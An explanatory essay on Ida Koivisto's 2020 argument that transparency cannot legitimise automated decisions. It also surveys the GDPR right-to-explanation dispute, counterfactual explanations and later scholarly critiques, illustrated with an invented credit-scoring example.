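# Ida Koivisto's "Thinking Inside the Box": the limits of transparency in automated decision-making

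## Automated decisions, black boxes and the GDPR before 2020

*Thinking inside the box* (2020), by Ida Koivisto, is a working paper of the European University Institute in Florence. An essay under the same title appeared in the Toronto journal *C4eJ* in February 2020. Koivisto, a scholar of public law at the University of Helsinki, argues that transparency cannot make automated decisions legitimate in the way its supporters expect. Lawyers and AI ethicists read the paper because she questions a remedy that was already part of EU law and most AI ethics codes.

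Koivisto uses the term automated decision-making, or ADM, for decisions that a computer system makes without human influence. For example, a tax office's software may compare a return with figures from employers and banks, then issue the assessment without any official looking at the file. In private business, the usual example is credit scoring. A company feeds an applicant's payment history and other data into a model to produce a score, which a lender's software uses to refuse the loan or set the interest rate.

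The black box problem is uncertainty about how an automated decision-making system turns its inputs into outputs. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this uncertainty in 2016, and Goodman and Flaxman (2016) brought the distinction into the legal debate in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*.

Burrell's first source of opacity is secrecy. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people could learn which data SCHUFA, a credit bureau, had used to calculate their scores, but that the formula, the weights and the comparison groups could stay secret, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi report in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The second source is a lack of technical literacy. Even if SCHUFA had published everything, most of its customers would have learned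 little, because most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is complexity, which can keep even experts from understanding how a model reaches its results. Anyone with some training can see how much each factor counts in a linear model. But a random forest averages over many separate decision trees, and a neural network spreads its calculations over layers of numerical weights that mean nothing individually.

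Calls for transparency often treat disclosure, explanation and accountability as one remedy. Disclosure gives people the code, training data or scoring formula itself, with little editing. An explanation is an account prepared for someone else to understand, such as a bank's letter telling an applicant that two missed payments counted most. Accountability means that an actor must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences, as a bank must answer to a court or supervisory authority. A bank could publish its formula and write clear letters without being accountable to anyone. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues pointed out in *Transparency you can trust* (2019) that an explanation does not justify a decision or spare anyone its effects.

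### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It has applied directly in every member state since May 2018, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the GDPR, the "data subject" is the person the data describe, and the "controller" is the organisation responsible for processing the data.

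Article 5(1)(a) makes transparency a general principle by requiring controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner in relation to the data subject". Felzmann and colleagues describe the principle as a catch-all that lawyers invoke when no more specific rule applies.

The GDPR has more concrete rules for automated decisions, and three of them share the same wording. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require the controller to tell the person that automated decision-making exists and to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to ask for the same information at any time.

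Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Whether this bans such decisions or only lets people object to them is debatable. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards, including at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision.

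The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, which arose under the earlier law of 1995, the German court found no automated decision because the software had only helped to prepare a decision that a human made. Wachter and colleagues saw a loophole, since a company might escape the rules by adding a person who does almost nothing at the end of the process. Europe's data protection authorities were stricter in their draft guidelines of 2017, under which token human involvement would not exempt a decision, as Selbst and Powles note in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). EU judges have since considered credit scores under the GDPR itself.

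None of these articles explicitly grants a right to an explanation. That right appears in Recital 71, in the preamble, which adds to the safeguards of Article 22 a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret unclear articles, but they are not legally binding. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may clarify a legal rule but cannot itself be one. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, called the result a "strange mishmash of texts" and thought that states might interpret it differently.

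### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Goodman and Flaxman were writing for computer scientists. Their abstract started the dispute by claiming that the new law would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let people ask why an algorithm had decided as it did about them. Their legal argument is only a few lines long. Selbst and Powles noticed that the first version relied on Recital 71, while a later one dropped the recital and relied on "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14. Goodman and Flaxman also said that an explanation should, at a minimum, show how input features relate to predictions, so that one can tell, for example, whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for an applicant from a minority.

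Wachter and colleagues replied that no such right exists. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a particular decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. A credit bureau, for example, can describe the kinds of data it uses and what a score is for before it scores anyone, but it can tell an applicant which of her data counted, and how heavily, only after it has scored her. The supposed right was to the reasons for a particular decision after it had been made, and they looked for it in each part of the GDPR that might contain it.

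They did not find a right to an explanation in Article 22(3), and the drafting history suggests that it was left out deliberately. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting the right in the binding text. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed putting it in a recital instead, and the final law follows the Council. Articles 13 and 14 do not provide the right either, because they require the controller to give notice when it collects the data, before there is a decision to explain.

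Article 15 is harder for Wachter and colleagues to reconcile with their argument, because a person can invoke it after a decision. They argued that "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects, and that the German version refers to the effects the controller intends. The 1995 directive had already granted access to the "logic involved", and most national authorities had taken this to mean general information about the system. Germany had also enacted a separate duty to explain unfavourable automated decisions, which would have been pointless if the access right already included one. They concluded that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system functions. However, they conceded that the wording of Article 15 does not settle the matter, and that courts might read a duty to explain into the "suitable measures" of Article 22.

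Selbst and Powles argued that both earlier papers had passed too quickly over the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". To them, this is a right to explanation, whether or not anyone calls it that. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who is presumably not an engineer. Their proposed test was whether it lets her understand the decision well enough to contest it or to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. Other language versions support this reading. The French text, for example, uses *informations utiles*, or useful information.

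Selbst and Powles also challenged the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. They argued that a trained model generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who has a complete explanation of the model and knows the inputs can work out the individual decision. This is correct, but it supports their reading less than it seems to, because neither side thinks that the GDPR demands a complete explanation. If a bank lists the features in its model but leaves out the weights, customers learn something about the system and almost nothing about why they were refused. Selbst and Powles answered that such a list is not much of an explanation, so their reading depends entirely on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

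The drafting history is strong evidence against finding a right to explanation in Article 22, but much weaker evidence against finding it in Articles 13 to 15, where Selbst and Powles place it. The two sides also disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wachter and colleagues accepted a limited right to explanation of a system's functionality, meaning how it works in general. The two sides still disagreed about whether a person could find out why her own case was decided as it was.

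### Counterfactuals, or explaining without opening the box

Two of the scholars who denied the right soon proposed a way to give people reasons anyway. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for a decision to come out otherwise. In their opening example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells him that it would have lent him the money if he earned £45,000. The general form of such an explanation is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and that it would have returned *p*′ if they had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with everything else constant.

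To find such a statement, a programmer leaves the trained model as it is and searches for inputs that produce the desired score while staying as close as possible to the person's real data. "Close" needs a definition, and the choice matters. The paper's test case is a model that scores law students from their undergraduate grades, their score on the law school admission test and their race. With ordinary squared distance the search preferred to alter the grades, merely because grades run on a much shorter scale than test scores. One of the remedies was to divide each change by the typical spread of that variable:

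*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *x* is the person's real data, *x*′ is the altered version, *k* runs over the variables, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable *k* across the dataset. With this measure, the search left the grades unchanged and altered little else. For one black student with a test score of 28.0, it found that the model would have predicted an average result if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This showed that race affected the prediction, without anyone having to inspect the network's weights.

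Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. In their view, none of this requires explaining a system's inner workings, so controllers could keep their trade secrets. Few people could follow such an explanation anyway, since a modern network at the time had more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items. Wachter and her colleagues recommended counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including partly automated ones, which goes well beyond what they thought the GDPR required.

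Under this method, the loan applicant learns what threshold applied to him, but not whether it is defensible. Many counterfactuals will be true of the same refusal, so someone has to choose which ones to send. The paper suggests considering what the person can change, among other things, but sets no rule. The calculation also treats the variables as independent. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may reset his length of employment to zero and have this count against him.

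### Transparency in the ethics codes

Outside the law, companies, governments and professional bodies were rapidly publishing ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all 84.

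The count overstates the agreement. Jobin and colleagues grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency, so a document calling for the release of source code and one calling for a plain-language summary both added to the 73. The documents differed widely on what developers should reveal. Some listed the source code or the uses of data, others the system's limitations, the people responsible for it or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, and proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

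The codes also gave different reasons for transparency. Most presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, some cited legal benefits or public trust, and a few mentioned democracy. Reducing harm aims at decisions that are legitimate in the sense of being justified, while building trust aims at decisions that the people living under them accept as legitimate. Felzmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that the transparency the GDPR requires might not be enough to achieve the benefits people associate with transparency.

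Still, the articles and the codes share the assumption that we can look inside the black box, see what is wrong and repair it, which Koivisto described in *Can transparency make automated decision-making understandable?*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). The abstract of the 2020 paper divides this assumption into two steps: transparency will solve the black box problem, and solving it will make automated decisions legitimate. Koivisto denies that transparency can solve the black box problem.

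## The argument of the 2020 paper

In February 2020, Koivisto gave an interview for *The Paradox of Algorithmic Transparency*, a University of Toronto podcast about the frequent calls for transparency in machine learning. *C4eJ* published Koivisto's essay the same year. By 4 June, the European University Institute had the working paper in its repository as number 2020/01 in its Academy of European Law series.

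The paper is part of a longer project. Koivisto wrote about transparency in global governance in 2016, and in 2021 she published two articles, one in Finnish and one in English, that explain parts of the same theory. Some of her most distinctive terms come from these other texts.

### The argument step by step

1. Transparency appeals to people because it promises "unmediated visibility", a direct view of power with nothing and nobody in between.
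2. People expect that seeing leads to understanding, that understanding lets them control those in power, and that power under such control is legitimate.
3. Governance and the logic of an algorithm have no appearance of their own, so somebody has to construct one before anyone can look at it.
4. Constructing an appearance means choosing what to show and how to show it, as in a stage performance.
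5. Transparency therefore cannot give people a direct view of automated decisions, and cannot make those decisions legitimate in the way its supporters expect.

The abstract of the 2020 paper contains the promise of unmediated visibility, the conclusion, and what Koivisto calls her main claim, that transparency is "inherently performative in nature and cannot but be so". On page 9 she links seeing to understanding, writing that transparency "assumes that when we see by ourselves, we can understand what is happening" (quoted in Busuioc, Curtin and Almada 2022, *Reclaiming transparency*). She had made the link to control earlier, in *The anatomy of transparency* (2016), which traced the appeal of transparency to a promise of making power visible and therefore controllable. Her two 2021 articles explain why abstractions need a constructed appearance.

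Koivisto adds that someone who can witness reality directly needs no verbal explanation, and that the ideal of transparency makes explanations seem less reliable than observation (p. 10). A resident who sits through a council meeting, for example, does not need the mayor's account of it.

Koivisto's 2021 Finnish article, *Miksi läpinäkyvyyden ihanne globalisoituu?* ("Why is the ideal of transparency globalising?"), describes two ways that seeing could lead to control. Citizens who see how their rulers use power can replace them. Rulers who know that citizens are watching may also behave better, as Jeremy Bentham argued. Koivisto notes that the second effect requires a conscious actor. This matters for automated decisions because a scoring model will not treat applicants more fairly when someone inspects it. Only the people who build, buy or use the model can react to being watched.

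### Transparency as performance

Koivisto uses "performative" in a sense closer to theatre than to the philosophy of language, where an utterance is performative if it does something, as when a registrar declares a couple married. In the 2016 paper she argued that theatre imagery underlies the positive sense of transparency, while the negative sense concerns failed self-presentation, which may cause embarrassment or ruin a strategy. The Finnish article gives the example of people saying "You're so transparent!" to someone whose pretence has failed.

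Koivisto concludes from these two senses that people value transparency only when somebody has planned it and controls it. An authority may earn praise for opening its files on purpose, but probably not for having them leaked. Planned transparency is therefore a form of impression management, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for people's efforts to control how others see them.

The argument from ordinary language is weak, since one word can have two unrelated uses. Koivisto considers this objection and replies that little would change if we spoke of openness or honesty instead. But she concedes that people rarely reproach anyone for openness or honesty in this way, which suggests that the insult is specific to the word "transparent" and has little to do with disclosure. Her point about impression management doesn't depend on this argument, because a tax office that chooses which documents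 to publish has an interest in looking competent whether or not it calls the publication transparency.

### Icono-ambivalence

Koivisto uses the term icono-ambivalence for distrusting images while depending on them. *The Digital Rear Window*, Koivisto's 2021 article in English, credits the underlying idea to the 2016 paper.

The distrust is iconoclastic, a term that comes from the iconoclasts who destroyed religious images. People who demand transparency want to lift the veil, remove the mask or open the black box because they assume the real thing is hidden there. The glass walls and ceilings of some government buildings are symbols of the same hope.

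Transparency is iconophilic, or friendly to images, because it depends on them. Removing what blocks the view is often not enough. A visitor looking through the glass wall of a ministry sees people at desks, but not the ministry's authority or how it spends public money. Someone has to make these visible by producing minutes, statistics, reports or charts, all of which Koivisto counts as images in a broad sense.

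Images of this kind are hard to check. Koivisto borrows the legal scholar Richard Sherwin's distinction between copying an appearance and illustrating an idea. Anyone who knows the sitter can tell whether a portrait photograph is a good likeness, but power has no visible appearance to compare with an annual report, so people cannot tell how much of the report is self-serving distortion. Koivisto also does not think that lifting the veil is more innocent than constructing an image, since an institution that lifts its own veil has planned that too.

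This account fits a ministry better than a scoring model. The Finnish article concedes that the algorithm behind an automated decision may have an appearance, but says that seeing it does not necessarily help anyone understand. That is a different problem from having no appearance. A bank's minutes describe a meeting, and may describe it badly, whereas the formula and weights of its scoring model produce the scores. Anyone who has them and an applicant's data can recalculate her score. The formula's meaning is still not visible, because a table of weights does not show why the model treats two similar people differently, or whether it should. So the third step of the argument holds for the reasons behind an automated decision, but not for the calculation itself.

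### The truth–legitimacy trade-off

The Finnish article also sets out what Koivisto calls the truth–legitimacy trade-off (*totuus-hyväksyttävyysvaihtokauppa*). An institution that controls its own disclosure can win more acceptance, but only by leaving out some of the truth. If it loses control, outsiders may see more of the truth, but that probably includes things that damage the institution's image, so they are unlikely to accept it. The article grew out of a talk Koivisto gave in October 2019, so the idea may be older than the publication date suggests.

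Legitimacy here means acceptance by the people subject to power. A leak can reduce that acceptance while helping to make future decisions more justified. If a newspaper publishes a benefits agency's risk model and the agency then removes a discriminatory variable, the public may trust the agency less although its decisions have improved.

The trade-off also depends on what there is to hide. Koivisto says only that the unfiltered truth will probably contain damaging material. A lender with a simple, defensible formula could publish all of it and lose little, but one with an embarrassing formula has a strong reason to filter what it publishes. If customers cannot tell the two apart, a polished account from either is poor evidence that its decisions are fair.

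### From seeing to explaining

Even complete disclosure of a complex model does not make it understandable. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, had already questioned whether anyone could ever open a black box, and whether doing so would be enough. Lawyers and computer scientists increasingly turned to explanations instead, and to related terms such as explainability, interpretability and intelligibility. Koivisto takes this vocabulary as a sign that people no longer expect transparency alone to produce understanding.

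Koivisto thinks the shift from transparency to explanation has drawbacks. Busuioc and colleagues quote her remark, on page 20 of the 2020 paper, that "explanation includes more human influence than sheer transparency". People become "passive recipients of simplified information" and depend more and more on intermediaries who translate for them. In a 2021 interview with the FCAI, Koivisto said that the message of transparency is to see for yourself and not rely on what others say, while the message of explanation would be "do not believe what you see, let me explain instead". Second-hand knowledge would then count for more than first-hand knowledge.

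An invented lender illustrates the problem. It calculates each applicant's score from her income and debt, in thousands of pounds, and from a list of flagged postcodes:

score = 2 × income − 2 × debt − 10 (if the postcode is flagged)

The lender requires 40 points for a loan. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and lives in a flagged postcode, so it refuses her. Any of three changes would have been enough:

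| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 20 − 10 | 30 |
| Income of £35,000 | 70 − 20 − 10 | 40 |
| Debt of £5,000 | 60 − 10 − 10 | 40 |
| Postcode not flagged | 60 − 20 | 40 |

The lender can therefore choose among three true counterfactual explanations. If it mentions her income, she may ask for a pay rise. If it mentions her debt, she may pay off a credit card and blame herself for the refusal. If it mentions her postcode, she may suspect that the list stands in for ethnicity and see a lawyer. The lender has an obvious reason to give one of the first two, and can do so without saying anything false.

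A mathematical rule for choosing the closest counterfactual would only shift the choice to how distance is measured. The measure that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed divides each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, so it would pick whichever of income and debt varied more across the data. It could not handle the postcode if fewer than half the applicants lived in flagged areas, because the deviation of that yes-or-no variable would then be zero. A programmer would have to decide how much weight to give a change of postcode, and this decision could determine whether the applicant learns about the list.

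Publishing the formula would reveal all three explanations at once, which supports the objection that some disclosures are less mediated than others. Even then, the applicant would not know how the lender chose the postcodes or why it requires 40 points.

Koivisto also contrasts seeing and explaining less sharply in her later work. The Finnish article distinguishes a democratic form of transparency, in which citizens watch their rulers, from an administrative one, in which an authority justifies a decision to the person it affects. The authority states the grounds for the decision, how it applied them and what the person can do if she disagrees. Koivisto compares this to legal argument and counts it as transparency. If this is transparency, explaining a refusal to an applicant does not reverse the ideal, since officials have long had to give reasons. The reversal is a more serious problem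 for public scrutiny, where a journalist or researcher wants to examine the lender's whole system but receives a summary.

### Is transparency inherently performative?

The word "inherently" suggests that Koivisto is making a conceptual claim. Anyone who shows something has to select it and put it in some form, so every act of transparency involves mediation. This is hard to deny, but X-rays and audited accounts also involve mediation and can still be reliable. To show that transparency misleads people, Koivisto needs a further, empirical claim about what institutions do when they select and arrange information.

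Some evidence for it comes from *Theatres of algorithmic transparency* (2020), a University of Warwick thesis reporting an ethnography begun in 2018 at Etalab, the French government's open data task force. The thesis found that effective calls for algorithmic transparency in French public bodies required staging identities, issues and the algorithms themselves. Flyverbom (2016), in *Transparency*, had made a similar point in theoretical terms, describing transparency as managing what people can see. Fieldwork in one country can show that staging happens and how it works, but not that it is unavoidable or always favours the institution.

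The conceptual claim refutes the promise of a completely unmediated view, but few concrete proposals include that promise. The GDPR requires "meaningful information", which somebody has to prepare, and counterfactual explanations are designed to leave the system's inner workings undisclosed. Koivisto could answer that such measures get their authority from the ideal of an unmediated view. A bank that calls its letter transparent invites customers to trust the letter as if they had looked for themselves. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the word "transparent", but it does not show that the letter is useless.

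### Human officials

The first four steps also apply to decisions made by people. Koivisto developed the theory for governance in general, and she writes in the 2020 abstract that automated decisions make the hidden logic of transparency "visible in a new way". Nobody can see the reasoning of an official who refuses a permit, either. Her written reasons are a construction, perhaps composed after she had made up her mind, and she has an interest in looking careful and impartial.

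If mediation disqualifies explanations of automated decisions, it also disqualifies hers. In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) start instead from the standard of explanation that administrative law already sets for humans. They criticise scholars for not applying that standard to automated decisions, and they propose an "administrative Turing test" for continually checking decisions made with AI support. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers can pass for a person's.

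Koivisto's worry remains under the human standard, because a computer could produce reasons that read like an official's but have little to do with how it reached its decision. People can do the same, though, and the lender's model is easier to check in one respect. An auditor can run it twice on the same applicant, with and without the flagged postcode, and see the score change by ten points, whereas nobody can make an official decide the same case again with no memory of the first time. But a tribunal can question the official about her reasons, while for the model it has to question the people who chose the postcodes and the weights.

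Koivisto told the FCAI that in automation, human understanding seems to be something to surpass, yet also the guiding principle of legitimacy. Her argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer human decisions, and it raises the question of whether officials' explanations ever deserved the confidence that people now want to place in explanations of algorithms.

### Failing to solve and failing to help

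In the 2020 abstract, Koivisto writes that transparency cannot "resolve" the black box problem. But the problem is uncertainty, which transparency can reduce without eliminating. A loan applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score by ten points still does not know the rest of the formula, but she may know enough to bring a discrimination claim. A court likewise would not need to understand the lender's whole model to find that the lender used a forbidden factor. The argument that transparency does not help to make decisions legitimate because it does not give a complete and direct view works only if legitimacy requires such a view, and courts and auditors routinely reach judgments without one.

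Partial information can also do harm. Suppose the lender mentions only income. The applicant learns something useful, one way to get a loan, but she may also conclude that her address had nothing to do with the refusal and never complain. A true explanation would then have made the decision more acceptable to her without making it more justified.

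## How Koivisto and other scholars developed and disputed it, 2021–2026

In *The Digital Rear Window*, published in 2021 in *Critical Analysis of Law*, Koivisto extends her theory from automated decisions to almost everything people learn online. She began writing the essay in the spring of 2020, during Toronto's lockdown, when she knew the city mostly through her screens and the glass back wall of her high-rise apartment.

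### A second layer of mediation

In the 2020 paper, whoever prepares a disclosure comes between the public and the decision. Online, software does too. Koivisto calls this a "twofold mediation of reality", because transparency is already a medium and algorithms then determine how the disclosed information reaches people. For example, a health ministry chooses which infection figures to publish, and a social media algorithm determines which users see them. Newspaper editors once made similar selections, but people knew they were reading a newspaper, whereas an algorithm that sorts information is harder to notice.

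A feed also shows different things to different people, so two citizens can both look for themselves and find different facts. Koivisto thinks transparency can serve democracy only if people share an understanding of reality, and concludes that transparency's connection with truth "may be unraveling". Her evidence for the danger to democracy includes a 2019 survey of 979 technology experts and activists, in which 49 per cent expected technology to weaken democracy over the next decade and 33 per cent expected technology to strengthen it. These forecasts concern democracy in general, and are little evidence of whether people see different versions of the same public record.

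A bank's refusal letters can also have two layers of mediation, even though no feed sorts them. If the bank uses counterfactual explanations, one program refuses the loan and another searches for the statement that the bank sends. The applicant then depends on the settings of both programs.

Koivisto also disputes the common assumption that transparency creates trust. Following the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, she calls transparency and trust antonyms, since people who can see what is happening do not need to trust anyone about it. This is true of any single fact, but people also use what they have checked to judge what they cannot check. If a lender's published formula matches its scores year after year, its customers have some reason to believe it about other things.

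The pandemic is a difficult case for the theory, as Koivisto partly acknowledges. She writes that, unlike power or government, the virus is not an abstraction, and it infects people whether or not anyone represents it plausibly. A scoring formula resembles the virus in this respect, because it produces the same scores however the lender describes it.

### AlgoT and *The Transparency Paradox*

Koivisto also led the University of Helsinki's *AlgoT* research project, which started from the hypothesis that algorithmic transparency "fails to provide sufficient legitimacy and normative counterbalance" for algorithmic decisions. This is more cautious than the 2020 abstract, because "sufficient" leaves open that transparency might contribute something. One narrower hypothesis was that lawyers and other experts run the performance of transparency and may be protecting their own expertise. The researchers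 planned to combine legal analysis with qualitative fieldwork.

In 2021, halfway through the project, Koivisto told the FCAI what the team had found so far. People increasingly recognised that transparency could not guarantee legitimacy, and transparency did not necessarily lead anyone to understand a system or do anything about it. The first finding describes a change in the debate, not how people react to disclosures.

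Riikka Koulu, the project's deputy leader, was more interested in how people build these systems. The GDPR requires controllers to consider transparency when they design their data processing. In *Crafting Digital Transparency*, she argues that this "transparency by design" gives no meaningful control, because it draws attention to the finished product and away from the people who made choices while building it.

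Koulu gives the example of a web service that a Finnish employment authority ran for unemployed people claiming benefits. The authority had optimised and tested it only for laptops, but most jobseekers used phones, on which important content was inaccessible. Phone users left required fields empty as a result, and the authority demanded money back from them. Finland's Chancellor of Justice found that the authority should have considered how people would use the service. A record of who tested the service, and on which devices, might have revealed this problem, but a complete account of the benefit rules would not have. Koulu would make such design processes transparent and add accessibility and usability as goals, since both can be measured. Koivisto's theory also applies to design records, because people write them.

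Koivisto states that theory most fully in *The transparency paradox* (2022), a nine-chapter book on governance in general. There the truth–legitimacy trade-off follows an "either-or logic", meaning that transparency can provide truth or legitimacy but not both. This claim is stronger than "trade-off" suggests, since most trade-offs allow some of each. A tax office that published an embarrassing error rate and refunded everyone it overcharged, for example, would reveal the truth and may well gain acceptance by doing so. One such case would disprove the either-or rule, though not the weaker claim that truth and legitimacy tend to conflict.

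Busuioc and colleagues cite the book when they write that the step from seeing to knowing becomes less secure with complex algorithmic systems. Koivisto then returned to the subject of government and edited a collection on transparency in the EU with Maarten Hillebrandt and Päivi Leino-Sandberg. Guerreiro Teixeira reviewed the collection in *(In)visible European Government* (2024).

### The case for disclosure

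Deirdre Curtin, a professor of EU law in Florence, was listed as one of three commentators for the University of Helsinki's *Book launch* (2022) of *The Transparency Paradox* on 12 December. Eleven days later, she, Madalina Busuioc and Marco Almada published *Reclaiming transparency*. They accept Koivisto's account of transparency as a promise of unmediated visibility and share her worry about intermediaries who explain things on other people's behalf. They conclude that the law should require more disclosure.

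Busuioc and colleagues distinguish a logic of disclosure, under which an institution hands over the material itself, from a logic of communication, under which it keeps the material and tells people about it. Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank, which wrote in its 2003 annual report that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. They regard this as a strategy for withholding raw information while appearing open.

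Busuioc and colleagues prefer raw material because it gives officials fewer opportunities to manipulate it. Someone who summarises a meeting can leave out an awkward remark without saying anything false, but would have to falsify a full transcript to remove it. They admit that raw material is harder to use, but most citizens do not have to read it themselves, because journalists, researchers and regulators can do so and raise the alarm.

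Such people have sometimes managed without disclosure. For example, researchers diagnosed racial bias in an American healthcare algorithm applied to more than 200 million people. But outsiders studying a secret model can often only guess at what causes a disparity. After journalists and computer scientists partly reconstructed COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending, some of the researchers concluded that it "may still be biased, but we can't tell".

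In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, even the authority lacked information. The tax administration used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When people challenged the system, officials said they themselves could not access its inputs. The Netherlands Court of Audit later examined nine public-sector algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements. The audit is good evidence for letting an expert body inspect such systems, but it is less certain that publishing the code would have protected the families.

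A common objection to disclosure is that it lets people game a system. Busuioc and colleagues answer with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that gaming good criteria is harmless, because a borrower who pays off an overdraft to raise her score has also become a better risk. The argument works for credit scoring but less well for tax audits. A fraudster who learns that the office checks expense claims above €5,000 can avoid the check by claiming €4,900, without becoming more honest.

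Busuioc and colleagues wrote about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which differs in several respects from the law the EU adopted. The proposal required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them, but largely let the companies selling the systems decide what was sufficient. Market surveillance authorities could demand source code if they needed it, but had to keep it confidential. The proposal gave people affected by a decision no right to information about the system.

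They would instead give public bodies a duty to disclose, and make suppliers waive trade secrecy in their contracts. Public bodies would also use models that people can follow, provided these perform well enough. This last proposal partly answers Koivisto's objection that seeing does not produce understanding, because the models people see would be ones they can follow.

### Koivisto's possible reply

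Koivisto's own texts suggest an answer to the argument about raw material. In *The Digital Rear Window*, Koivisto observes that most of the constructed appearances on which transparency relies are documents, so disclosure would replace one construct with another. If a benefits agency published its training data unaltered, a column marked "suspected fraud" would record what caseworkers suspected, and they may have suspected some groups more readily than others. Ordinary citizens would still depend on intermediaries, such as journalists or statisticians, to tell them this.

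This is a fair criticism of the claim that disclosure involves "little or no mediation", but it is much less effective against the practical case for disclosure. Mediation comes in degrees. Koivisto recognises this in another 2021 text, quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, where she writes that the more mediated an object becomes, "the less immediacy there can be". Intermediaries also differ. Two newspapers can examine the same dataset and contradict each other, but an applicant who receives only the bank's letter has nothing to compare it with. In her essay, Koivisto herself cites the legal scholar David Pozen's view that an overabundance of data makes trusted intermediaries more important.

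Busuioc and colleagues are closer to Koivisto on legitimacy than they appear. They agree that disclosure alone does not make power legitimate, but deny that it was ever supposed to. In their view, transparency only makes things visible, and courts, parliaments and the media must then question those responsible. If an authority publishes its code and nobody acts on it, they see a failure of accountability rather than transparency.

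This defence makes disclosure rather hard to criticise, since supporters can blame every disappointing result on whoever failed to use the information. Sometimes the blame is deserved, as when a parliamentary committee ignores a readable audit. But if the committee receives millions of numerical weights without the data or staff to test them, the disclosure was probably badly chosen.

### Explanations that mislead

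Busuioc and colleagues also rely on technical research into post-hoc explanations, which developers produce after building a model that people cannot understand. A common method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin pointed out that the second model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. It may even use different features from the original.

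The invented lender that subtracts ten points for a flagged postcode shows how this could happen. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them in flagged areas. Of those 200, 190 rent their homes, while only 10 of the other 800 do. The lender builds an explanation model that subtracts ten points for renting and ignores postcodes:

| Applicants | Number | Real deduction | Deduction in the explanation |
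|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged area, rents | 190 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged area, owns | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Other area, rents | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other area, owns | 790 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation gives the right score for 980 of the 1,000 applicants but is wrong about the reasons for those scores. An auditor could learn about the postcodes by running the real model, but not from the explanation and its 98 per cent accuracy rate alone.

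Busuioc and colleagues cite several studies that make this a practical concern. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust in a model. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide bias from outside auditors. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial contexts, where those giving and requesting an explanation have opposing interests, as a lender and a rejected applicant often do.

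These studies show what someone can do with an explanation, but not how often companies do it. An imitation of a model may be false, as in the table, while a counterfactual found by querying the real model is true of that model but may be selective. Slack and colleagues add that the owner can prepare the model to produce convenient counterfactuals. In either case, the remedy is to give an independent party access to the system, which need not mean publishing it. Söderlund, in a doctoral thesis on EU technology law, argues that enforcement depends on transparency towards oversight bodies, though transparency towards individuals remains relevant.

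### Acceptable explanations and legal reasons

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, who are among the scholars Busuioc and colleagues criticise, discuss the harms of "full transparency" and compare finding relevant information in it to finding a needle in a haystack. They are concerned with perceived legitimacy, meaning whether the public accepts decisions. They think people accept a decision more readily when they get understandable reasons for it and know whom to hold responsible. Publishing the code and the deliberations behind it could overload people, or disappoint them by showing how untidy real decision-making is. Officials who deliberate in public may also avoid asking basic questions for fear of looking stupid.

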